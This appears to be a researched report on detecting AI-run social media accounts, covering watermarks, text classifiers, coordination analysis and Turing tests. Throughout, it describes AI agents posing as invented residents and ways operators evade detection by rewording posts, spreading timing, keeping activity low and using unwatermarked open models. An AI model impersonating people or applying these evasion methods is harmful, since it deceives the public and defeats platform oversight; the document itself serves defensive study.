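Attackers have already used false accusations to harass people. Messages in some of the Twitch raids tried to link a particular streamer to organising them, though that streamer was not in the chat and did not own the channel. The plan to portray Uyghur journalists as foreign fronts relied on a similar idea, that readers can ignore what someone says if they doubt who is really speaking.

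Tools for reporting bots could make such accusations more powerful. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms show users which posts probably come from swarms, let them hide those posts, and pool their feedback as an early warning. They acknowledge that a swarm could abuse this system by reporting its human opponents as bots. Mass reporting would then work even against people who had broken no rule.

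Uncertainty about whether a person or an AI agent is responsible for a post can also protect abusers. A person who writes a vicious post can blame an agent, and an agent's operator can say that it acted alone. Shambaugh thought it unlikely that a human had pretended to be the agent MJ Rathbun, but he could not rule it out.

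## Can the words themselves show that a machine wrote them?

Software can often recognise a long passage of AI-generated text, but a single short comment rarely contains enough evidence. The three main methods are classifiers, which compare a text with examples of human and machine writing; predictability tests, which measure how easily a language model could have guessed the text; and watermark detectors, which check for a pattern the developer deliberately added. Even a correct result shows only that a machine helped to choose the words, which is also true of many honest comments.

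### Classifiers

To build a classifier, researchers collect texts they know people wrote and texts they know models wrote, then train software to tell them apart. Some classifiers use features chosen by hand, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Others adapt a small language model, which learns its own features from the examples. Both kinds give each text a score, and whoever uses the classifier must choose the score above which a text counts as machine-written.

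Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) contrasts watermarking with commercial detectors such as Pangram, which rely partly on ordinary phrasing that models overuse. Its examples are the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and the word "quietly". People use these too. Models' habits also change from one version to the next, so a classifier needs regular retraining.

### Predictability tests

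A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Models tend to choose likely tokens, so their writing is usually more predictable to another model than a person's is. Perplexity is the standard measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, and a low figure suggests that a machine wrote the text. The perplexity is 10 if the model gives the text's tokens a typical probability of one in ten, and 50 if the typical probability is one in fifty.

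Perplexity alone can mislead, because an unusual subject makes any text harder for a model to predict. Binoculars therefore uses two models. It divides how unpredictable the text is to the first model by how unpredictable the second model's predictions are to the first. Fast-DetectGPT compares the tokens in the text with others that a model might have chosen at the same points. Neither method needs examples of the suspect model's writing, which helps when nobody knows which model an operator used.

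### A watermark made of favoured words

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output so that software can recognise it later. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple version that works in four steps each time the model produces a token:

1. Software turns the previous token into a number and uses that number to start a random number generator.
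2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The software raises the scores of all the green tokens by a fixed amount.
4. The model chooses the next token using the adjusted scores.

The adjustment matters only when more than one next word is likely. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", so a small bonus for other words changes nothing. But if "street" and "road" are equally likely, the model will usually pick whichever is green.

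Anyone who knows the rule can recreate the lists from the text, without access to the model, and count the green tokens. Someone who has never heard of the rule will use them about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of tokens expected to be green by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the usual random variation in a text of that length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as watermarked if z is above 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 human texts in 100,000.

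Suppose the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, so γ is 0.25, and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 45 per cent. A passage of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, would have 90 green tokens instead of the 50 expected by chance. Dividing the surplus of 40 by the standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1, gives a z of about 6.5, which is strong evidence that the passage is watermarked.

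In a 20-token comment, the same 45 per cent is 9 green tokens, compared with the 5 expected by chance. The usual variation is √3.75, or about 1.9, so z is only 2.1. A platform could lower its threshold to catch such comments, but flagging every 20-token comment with at least 9 green tokens would wrongly flag about 4 per cent of human ones and still miss about 4 in 10 of the watermarked ones. At this watermark strength, a comment needs 75 tokens, or about 55 words, to reach a z of 4.

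A stronger watermark can be detected in less text. In one demonstration by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 28 of 36 tokens were green, where 9 would be expected by chance, giving a z-score of 7.4. But pushing the model harder towards green words can make its writing worse, and any watermark is hard to detect in a reply such as "Yes, I agree", because the model has few words to choose between.

Short comments are easier to check if they come from the same account, because their tokens can be counted together. Ten of Tom's 20-token comments about the bus lane add up to 200 tokens, which would bring z back to 6.5 if each had the same share of green tokens.

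### SynthID-Text

Google's SynthID-Text is the best-known watermark in everyday use. It chooses each token through a knockout tournament instead of giving some words a bonus. The software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may be drawn more than once. A secret key and the few preceding tokens determine a score for each candidate. The candidates are paired off, the higher score wins each pairing, and the model outputs the overall winner. Someone with the key can later recalculate the scores and check whether the tokens in a text scored unusually high.

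Anthropic, which uses a version of this method, gives the example of a sentence about weather that was "cold and…", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. Ordinarily a random number would determine the choice, but with the watermark, the key and the preceding words determine it, so the model may write "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next. Averaged over many possible keys, each word is as likely as it would be without the watermark. Google DeepMind tested the watermark on some Gemini users and found no significant difference in how often they gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

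The result of a check is still a matter of probability. The detector that Google provides for developers can answer "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and its user can set thresholds to get the false positive and false negative rates they want. (A false negative is a watermarked text that the detector misses.)

### Where watermarks are in use

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May that it was adding the watermark to text from the Gemini app and website. Text that other companies' software gets from Gemini also carries the watermark, according to a corrected reply in Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The public cannot easily check text for it, because the free detector described on Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page is for images, video and audio.

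Anthropic has watermarked new Claude models since August 2026 and has been adding the watermark to older ones. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that support it, although six of the older ones may not carry it reliably under some settings. The watermark applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through another company's cloud service. Only approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, can use the detector.

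OpenAI has been more cautious. It announced its own watermark, textGrain, in October 2026, but its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. *Text Written by AI Now Comes with a "Secret Code"* (Fan, 2026), a Chinese interview with textGrain's first author, Xiang Li, reports that OpenAI planned to watermark ChatGPT's output by default only in the European Union. Business customers elsewhere can turn it on. In OpenAI's tests on writing about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 95 per cent of 400-token passages and 80 per cent of 200-token ones, with a target of wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unmarked text.

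Newer methods may do better. The French developer Mistral announced one in December 2026, and Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports that it detected 91 to 95 per cent of 256-token passages with a false positive target of 0.1 per cent. Passages of that length are still much longer than most comments. The EU code of practice behind many of these launches doesn't require a watermark on text under 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields. Most of what Tom writes to Ruth would therefore not need one.

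Rewriting or translating a text weakens its watermark, and open-weight models, such as those behind the agents that The New York Times exposed, need not include one. The Next Web (2026) argued that a watermark is therefore more likely to catch honest users than people trying to deceive. It also noted that Anthropic had published no false positive or false negative rates, which editors and moderators would need to judge how much weight to give a result.

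### Checking a watermark without the key

Outsiders can't easily confirm that a watermark is there. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's without the key by having the model copy a sentence containing a particular run of digits and then choose one of four words. Because the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, it should push the choice in a consistent direction after each run of digits.

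Ten versions of this test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says it has one. Desyatirikov's experiments on an open model showed how this could happen. If the watermarking software treats text copied from the user's request as a repetition, it leaves the next word unmarked, and that is the word the test checks.

A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable's choices that was absent from two Claude models without watermarks. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and refused some runs of digits more than others, so the test failed the criteria set in advance for a positive result. A model from another company, which had no watermark, also showed a shift as large as Fable's. Desyatirikov therefore called the result inconclusive. One of the two Claude models showed a similar shift after Anthropic added the watermark to it, which makes a real watermark the more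 likely explanation. A platform without the key would have even less evidence, because it can't choose what an AI-run account writes.

### Tests on short posts

The strongest evidence for classifiers comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), which tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on human and AI text of various lengths and subjects. One of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. Its accuracy fell little on passages under 50 words, where the other detectors were less consistent. It was also the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5 per cent or less without missing much more AI text.

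A harder test is whether software can recognise a model imitating a particular person in a particular discussion. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, began with 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. For each message, they gave a language model the thread and a description of the writer based on earlier conversations. In half the trials, they also gave it five similar threads in which that person had taken part. The model then wrote its own reply of about the same length at the same point in the thread, much as a live system would.

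The researchers measured accuracy as how often a detector scored a random AI message higher than a random human one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1. They also tested the detectors on posts from fox8, the early Twitter botnet that used ChatGPT. They scored each post separately, then averaged the scores for each account.

| Detector | Imitated posts | Single fox8 posts | fox8 accounts |
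|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (predictability) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Binoculars (predictability) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OSM-Det (classifier trained on other social media text) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Classifier using hand-chosen features | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Best single classifier for fox8 accounts, trained on imitated posts | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The predictability tests did little better than guessing on single fox8 posts. The best classifiers did very well on the kind of text they had trained on, but were much weaker on single posts from a real network. OSM-Det likewise scored 0.999 on texts like those in its training but 0.62 on fox8.

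Averaging made the largest difference. With 20 posts from each account, the classifier scored about 0.97. The software in the original fox8 study could not do this, so it is progress. But those bots came from 2023, and researchers had found them because they gave themselves away. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their classifiers may struggle with more advanced bots.

Their other results suggest why. On the imitated posts, the most accurate classifier scored 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those over 150. Text was harder to detect when it came from the larger of the two models, and when the model had examples of the person's earlier conversations. An operator who cloned an activist's account, as the MEK-linked campaign did, would have thousands of such examples.

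The same classifier remained accurate in most of the languages tested, scoring at least 0.93 in 16 of them, but it scored only 0.73 in Chinese. These scores are not error rates, which would depend on where a platform set its threshold.

Detectors can also fail when a new model appears. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025) tested six in March 2025 on text from DeepSeek, the company whose model IntelEye later used. Two did extremely badly, and another was right only about 60 per cent of the time. Many also required a minimum text length. Jabarian and Imas's results are from August 2025, and the imitated posts came from models released that year, so neither study shows how well detectors handle text from the models of late 2026.

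### Who gets wrongly flagged

Detectors wrongly flag some groups' writing more often than others'. In a 2023 study, seven detectors mistook more than half of the English essays that Chinese students had written for a language exam for AI-generated text, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. One detector flagged nearly 98 per cent of the exam essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). People writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which are easy for a model to predict.

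*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes this study, reports that detectors flagged the students' essays much less often after the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's. Students who write their own essays could therefore use AI to avoid being falsely accused of using it.

These detectors are old, and some later results are better. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. But nearly all comments are shorter than that. The same paper says the evidence that detectors misjudge autistic people's writing is so far only anecdotal.

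Language ability may not fully explain a high score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that subject matter, the conventions of a field and personal habits can also raise a writer's score. Formal, formulaic writing seems especially likely to score high, and some of Ruth's neighbours probably write that way to the council.

### The base-rate problem

Even a good detector can flag more people than bots if bots are rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1 per cent, or 10,000, are AI-run. Its detector catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human accounts. It will flag 9,500 of the AI-run accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 human ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts will belong to real people.

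A lower false positive rate helps a lot:

| Humans wrongly flagged | AI-run accounts flagged | Human accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

Making a detector stricter usually means it catches fewer bots. Another way to make a detector's flags more reliable is to test fewer accounts, chosen using other evidence such as how they behave. If 10 per cent of the chosen accounts were AI-run, the original detector would be right in 91 per cent of the cases it flagged.

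An average error rate can also hide who is wrongly flagged. If 20,000 of the platform's human users write in a second language and the detector wrongly flags a quarter of them, they will make up 5,000 of the 9,900 people falsely accused, despite being only 2 per cent of human users.

A platform that tests every post and acts on a single flag could easily penalise people who write their own posts. If the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written posts, and its errors are independent, someone who has written 100 posts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag. Trokhymovych and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the scores across all of an account's posts, but they still say that nobody should use their classifiers to ban accounts automatically.

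### What a correct result proves

Suppose Ruth writes her own question about the August traffic count, then asks a chatbot to make it clearer. A detector may correctly flag many of the words as chosen by a model, but Ruth is a real resident asking about something she noticed. A neighbour who writes in Portuguese and has Claude translate the comment would leave an even clearer trace. Anthropic says Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word, whereas lightly proofread text may contain too few of Claude's choices for the watermark to be detected.

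Honest uses of AI could easily outnumber deceptive ones. Suppose the bus lane draws 1,000 comments, of which 200 come from residents who had help from AI and 10 come from an operator's AI-run accounts. A perfect detector would flag all 210, yet fewer than 5 per cent of the flagged comments would be the operator's. Better software would not solve this, because the detector has already correctly identified every comment that involved AI.

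Some researchers try to distinguish kinds of AI use. *CrisisFake* (2026), a test of detectors on short disaster posts, describes a system that sorts text into human-written, machine-generated, machine-polished and machine-translated. It also warns that "AI detection" is not one stable thing to measure. Finer categories would help a teacher who allows proofreading but not ghostwriting, but would help a moderator less, because an operator can have a model polish a human draft and an honest resident can have one write the whole comment.

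A watermark can't prove that a machine wrote a text either. Anthropic says its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that the watermark contains nothing that identifies the user. Li told Fan that a watermark is a lead for further checking and cannot show how much of a text a person wrote. Someone might also forge a watermark to make a human's writing look machine-made, so a study for the European Commission (2026) includes resistance to forgery among its criteria for judging these methods.

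A missing watermark proves little. Tom's comments might come from an open-weight model, they might be too short for a watermark to be detected, or the operator might be paying a person to write them. Tom is deceptive because he falsely claims to be a father of two who lives nearby, and no analysis of his wording can check that claim.

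## Can accounts and their coordination give an operation away?

Platforms and researchers can often identify accounts run by one operator from what they have in common, even when each one looks human. They compare which links the accounts share, when they post and whom they follow. These comparisons work best on large, busy networks whose accounts repeat one another, and less well when the operator varies the wording and timing. Tom's four accounts in one town's group would probably be too few to detect this way.

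### Judging one account at a time

Older bot detectors examine each account separately. Botometer, a tool from the Observatory on Social Media, uses more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account, including its profile, posts and connections with other users. It scores each account from 0 to 5, and a higher score means the account is more likely to be a bot.

With a threshold of 2.5, Botometer identified almost none of the 1,140 accounts in fox8, the botnet that used ChatGPT. This was partly because its makers had trained that version before ChatGPT's release, and partly because the accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, and on average they had 74 followers and about 150 tweets, a mixture of original posts, replies and retweets. Yang and Menczer, who studied the network, write that even experts could not easily recognise such accounts by inspecting them one at a time.

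The accounts looked much stranger as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas real users' follower counts vary enormously. Any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged replies as two accounts from a comparison group that had tweeted about AI.

Yang and Menczer found the network differently, by searching for tweets containing "as an ai language model", a phrase from ChatGPT's refusals that some accounts had posted by mistake. They noticed that several suspicious accounts linked to the same three websites, then collected every account that linked to one of those sites. The coordination was visible once someone knew where to look, but software scanning all of Twitter might have missed it.

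### A detector built for AI-run accounts

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, describe a newer detector designed for accounts like these. It still judges each account separately, using

- the profile, including the name, biography, creation date and follower count;
- the order in which the account posts, retweets and replies; and
- scores from two detectors of AI text, summarised across the account's tweets.

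The software measures how regular an account's behaviour is by writing O for each original tweet, R for each retweet and P for each reply, then compressing the string of letters as if it were a computer file. A repetitive string such as ORPORPORP shrinks more than an irregular one. The language model GPT-2 processes the profile text, a small neural network processes the numbers, and a classifier combines their outputs.

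TRACE-Bot classified 98.5 per cent of accounts correctly in a test on fox8, and 97.5 per cent on BotSim-24, a dataset of simulated bots and real users. The fox8 result works out at three missed bots out of 228 and four wrongly flagged humans out of 228. But when Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that it barely needed most of them:

| Information used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
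|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Order of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

The profile alone did as well as the full system on one dataset and better on the other. The order of actions did little better than guessing on the simulated bots. These results are weak evidence that behaviour exposes AI-run accounts. An operator could defeat a detector that relies on profiles by writing more convincing profiles or buying old accounts from real people.

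The test probably also overstates the detector's accuracy. Wang and colleagues divided the fox8 accounts at random into training and test groups, so the classifier had already trained on hundreds of accounts run by the same operator. Many of those accounts mentioned cryptocurrency in their profiles, which would help it recognise more of them but not another operator's bots. The human accounts came from datasets collected years before ChatGPT, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell old accounts from new ones. Half the accounts in the fox8 test were bots, so the detector's flags would be right less often on a real platform, where bots are much rarer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only English-language Twitter data and did not thoroughly test older kinds of bot.

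### Comparing accounts with one another

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method for finding accounts that work together. It assumes that people who act independently will seldom behave in nearly identical ways. An analyst

1. chooses something the operator's accounts would probably share, such as web links, images, hashtags or posting times, and lists what each account used;
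2. gives rare items more weight than popular ones;
3. calculates how similar each pair of accounts is;
4. keeps only the least probable connections, such as the most similar 0.5 or 1 per cent of pairs; and
5. groups the accounts that are still connected, and examines each group by hand.

The third step often uses cosine similarity. If every item has the same weight, this is the number of items both accounts shared, divided by the square root of the product of their total numbers of shared items. If Tom and another account each share four web links, and three are the same, their similarity is 3/√(4 × 4), or 0.75. If only one link is the same, it is 0.25.

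Weighting links by rarity can change these figures a lot. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a weight of ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. In a town group with 1,000 accounts, a link to the council's traffic report that 500 people share has a weight of about 1.1, and a link to an obscure blog that five people share has a weight of about 5.3. If the three links in common are as popular as the traffic report and each account's fourth link is as obscure as the blog, the similarity falls from 0.75 to 0.11. If the three links in common are the obscure ones and the fourth links are popular, it rises to 0.99.

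Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five Twitter datasets. In one, 23 accounts took turns using the same username within five days. In another, about the Hong Kong protests, they found three groups totaling 315 accounts that posted identical or nearly identical images. One group supported the protests and two opposed them.

Many of the coordinated accounts were probably run by people. Pacheco and colleagues could obtain bot scores for three of the five cases, and in two of those most of the coordinated accounts looked human. Unlike detectors of AI text, the method can expose a network whether its operator uses a language model, paid staff or both.

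Later researchers have combined more kinds of evidence. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* adapts the approach to video and reports one group of accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compares accounts by the retweets, hashtags, web links, images and vocabulary they share, and keeps only the most similar 0.001 per cent of pairs. Comparing vocabulary can link accounts that use similar language without copying whole sentences.

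### When high similarity means little

Two very active accounts can look coordinated just because both share popular items. To estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, Silva and colleagues reassign items to accounts at random, keeping each account as active and each item as popular as before. For two equally active accounts, the typical chance similarity rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten items to more than 0.9 when each has used 500.

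In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed threshold would have treated them the same way. But chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1 per cent of the time for the less active pair and more than 90 per cent of the time for the busier pair.

Even with this correction, the results were uneven. Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations that a platform had already identified. The best version averaged about 0.75 on the scale that Trokhymovych and colleagues used for AI-text detectors, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 on the Cuban one, but only 0.34 on one of the Iranian operations, where it usually rated ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operator's.

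The average also covers only about half of the roughly 9,800 accounts known to belong to the operations, because Silva and colleagues scored only those with enough activity to compare. For one Chinese operation, they scored 124 out of 699. An operator can therefore avoid the test by keeping each account's activity low.

### Does coordination still show when AI writes the posts?

Meta argues that accounts and their coordination can give an operation away. Although every network in its August 2026 report used some AI, the company says it identified them through behaviour, technical evidence and connections between accounts, which are hard to hide completely. For example, a Russian network that targeted Hungary renamed several dormant Pages at the same moment, just before its campaign began, a pattern that better-written posts would not have disguised.

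Schroeder and colleagues are less confident that coordination will give an operation away. They note that most tests look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, and argue that AI-run accounts can evade older tests by varying their posting times and using locally appropriate slang. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* makes a related argument from simulations in which each message looked natural and the agents' influence appeared only in the overall shift of opinion. A platform that saw such a shift would still have to work out whether people had changed their minds on their own.

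The best test of this disagreement, *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), hid artificial campaigns in real Telegram data. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran, and added groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Each invented channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts promoting a fictional claim. Because the researchers had written the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

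The campaigns were designed to differ in wording, timing and links. The channels copied one text, paraphrased it, translated it between English and Russian, or restated it in their own styles. Some campaigns posted within five minutes of a set time, while others spread their posts over six hours. In some campaigns the posts shared a web link, and in others they had none.

Among the traditional tests, the search for identical text missed campaigns that reworded their posts, the timing test missed those that spread their posts out, and the test for shared links missed those that left links out. Software that compared the meaning of posts did better. It found the busier campaigns even when they mixed two languages, but missed the quiet ones.

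These results support Schroeder and colleagues' warning about timing and wording, but they don't contradict Meta. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had only public data, whereas Meta can also check login addresses, devices and phone numbers. An operator can get 20 versions of a sentence from a language model much more easily than it can obtain 20 convincing sets of phones and internet connections.

Meta's evidence covers only the networks it found, so its report would look the same if AI had helped ten others escape detection. Meta found the network behind the fake International Burke Institute only after reviewing information from OpenAI, so its own signals were apparently not enough in that case. It is unclear whether Meta had already found the agent-run accounts that The New York Times exposed a month after Meta's report. Meta also expects the defenders' advantage to be temporary.

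Live replies are harder to compare than the posts in these tests. Tom's accounts answer different people in different words, and may never share a web link. Timing may not distinguish them either, because Ruth's real neighbours also post soon after she does. The accounts might still stand out because of the people they answer. An analyst could list the people each account replies to and compare those lists as they would lists of links. This would probably work better across a large platform than in a small group where everyone replies to the same few people.

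### Testing detectors on simulated swarms

Researchers rarely know every account in a real operation and have not yet had a confirmed autonomous swarm to study. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose running AI agents on an artificial social network and testing whether detectors can find them.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation with 50 agents. Ten had secret instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. In one version the ten knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they regularly reviewed their results and agreed on tactics.

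Telling the agents who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them plan together. Their posts became more alike, and they shared more of the same material. So a swarm may leave traces that existing methods can measure, even if nobody tells its members how to cooperate. But these agents were trying to spread a hashtag, not to avoid detection, and they made up a fifth of the population. A real operator could stop its agents from sharing one another's posts, and the agents would be hidden among far more people.

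A simulation can also mislead if its ordinary users are unrealistic. Besides adding campaigns to real data, Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated the same Telegram channels, using AI agents to imitate 100 of them. The simulation followed the daily rise and fall of discussion about the conflict fairly well. But on the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, the real channels' posts about the conflict rose to 10.6 times their usual number, while the simulated channels' posts little more than doubled.

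Every detector failed inside this simulation, including the one that compared meanings. Posts from the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than posts from the real ones, so a campaign repeating one claim no longer stood out. If Antonakaki and Ioannidis had tested only on simulated data, they would have wrongly concluded that comparing meanings was useless. Adding artificial campaigns to real discussions seems more informative, although real people can't respond to those campaigns as they would to Tom.

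### How soon a network becomes visible

Coordination tests need a history of each account's activity to compare. Pacheco and colleagues required at least five tweets with images in one case, eight tweets in another and ten retweets in a third. Their quickest test compared hashtags over a single day and required at least five tweets and five different hashtags from each account. Silva and colleagues required ten posts and ten different items, and ignored any item that fewer than ten accounts had used.

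Tom's accounts could avoid detection in two ways. If each shared two new links a day, they would need five days to reach ten, by which time the council might have voted. Links that only those four accounts shared would never count. *Israel-Hamas War on X* similarly leaves out groups of fewer than six accounts. These limits are sensible for studying a whole platform, where a few accounts often behave alike by chance, but they make the methods poorly suited to detecting a local operation.

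Analysts who follow a breaking story have even less data. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) covers cases where they lack the time or access to download every contributor's history. They may see only a few posts from each account, because operators' accounts and ordinary users also post about other things.

Some attacks can be detected without a long history. In the Twitch hate raids, dozens of unfamiliar accounts posted almost the same message within seconds, and that burst was suspicious in itself. An operator can avoid such a burst by spreading the messages over an evening and wording each one differently, but the slower pace gives moderators more time to respond.

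No published study appears to measure how long detectors take to find an operation after its first post. Most studies report how many accounts a method found in existing data, which in Pacheco and colleagues' case covered up to two years. Researchers could easily measure the delay with artificial campaigns, because they would know when each one started. It would also help to know how many people had read or replied to the accounts before the operation was detected.

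Meta publishes figures on fake accounts, but they don't show how quickly it finds influence operations. It told Canadian members of parliament that it often removes fake accounts within minutes of their creation, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. It said it had disabled more than two billion that year, over 99 per cent of them before any user reported them. Most of these were presumably not part of influence operations, and the percentage leaves out fake accounts that Meta never found. In its August report, Meta says it removed Russian networks before Hungary's election, but does not say how long each had been running.

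### Genuine campaigns that look coordinated

People who support the same cause often share the same links and slogans at the same time, sometimes because an organiser has asked them to. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found in one day of tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections had 404 accounts, all posting through "Backfire Trump", an app that messaged the president on its users' behalf about deaths from gun violence. Strangers can also post identical text because they used the same share button on a news site.

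Speed does not prove automation either. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's real Telegram data, about one in ten forwarded messages appeared within roughly two minutes of the original. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that users can come to behave similarly without any organiser.

If a traders' association on Ruth's street emailed 30 shopkeepers a link about the August traffic count, with suggested wording, and most posted it within an hour, they would look far more coordinated than Tom and his friends. But the shopkeepers are who they say they are, so under Meta's rule against false identities, a cluster like theirs might justify an investigation but not a ban.

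A successful operation can be even harder to tell from a real movement. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that once a campaign attracts many genuine users, the operator's accounts make up only a small part of the activity. It calls the general problem of separating authentic from inauthentic coordination "still largely unsolved". Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to make this problem harder by training swarms to copy the patterns of genuine grassroots campaigns.

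The errors may also favour one side of a dispute. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared the meaning of posts, false alarms were more common for channels with some political perspectives than for others. A platform that automatically hid every suspicious cluster could therefore silence one side's supporters more often than the other's, even if its software had no rule about politics.

Pacheco and colleagues chose strict thresholds to limit false alarms, and still recommend that people inspect each group before deciding whether it is malicious. In the bus lane example, a platform could check whether the 30 accounts log in from 30 different phones or from one office. But one Iranian network that Meta removed had used clean devices and disguised its internet addresses to avoid such overlaps.

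## Can a live speaker be checked for being human?

It is usually not possible to tell from a text conversation whether a speaker is human. People who chatted with both a human and a well-prepared language model for five or even fifteen minutes did no better than guessing when asked which was the human. Machines are still easier to detect in voice and video calls. Checks made in advance, such as scanning an identity document, don't depend on how well a model imitates people, but a person who passes one can still let a model write everything they post.

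### Turing tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a person exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 psychology students and 158 online survey workers. The questioner chatted with another participant and an AI system in side-by-side windows and had up to five minutes to decide which was the human. In a later round with 205 more online workers, each game lasted fifteen minutes.

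| AI system | Length of chat | How often players chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without one | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
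| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that players were paying attention. The persona instructions told the models to write like a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without a persona, the models were instructed only to pass as human and given some background about the game and recent news, and they usually failed. The scores with a persona matter here because AI-run accounts like Tom's already have personas.

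Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people it played against. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each conversation with their own idea of how humans and machines write, and many real people don't fit their idea of a human. The model was also playing a character, while the human participants were being themselves.

Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted how well participants could tell the AI from the human. The students did better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student 69 per cent of the time. This suggests that asking Tom about the town may not help Ruth expose him.

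A small Finnish test had a similar result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) started from the expectation that a model would struggle with Finnish language and culture, but in 36 games the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. A test this small could have missed a modest ability to spot the machine, but not a strong one.

These failures to identify the machine are recent. Jones and Bergen note that in earlier three-party tests, with older language models, people picked out the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. The models in their own tests all date from 2025 or before, so current ones may be better at passing as human.

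### Judging one stranger

Ruth can't compare Tom with a known human in a second window. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each player talk to one partner for five minutes, also without a second partner for comparison. Players judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real people only 67 per cent of the time.

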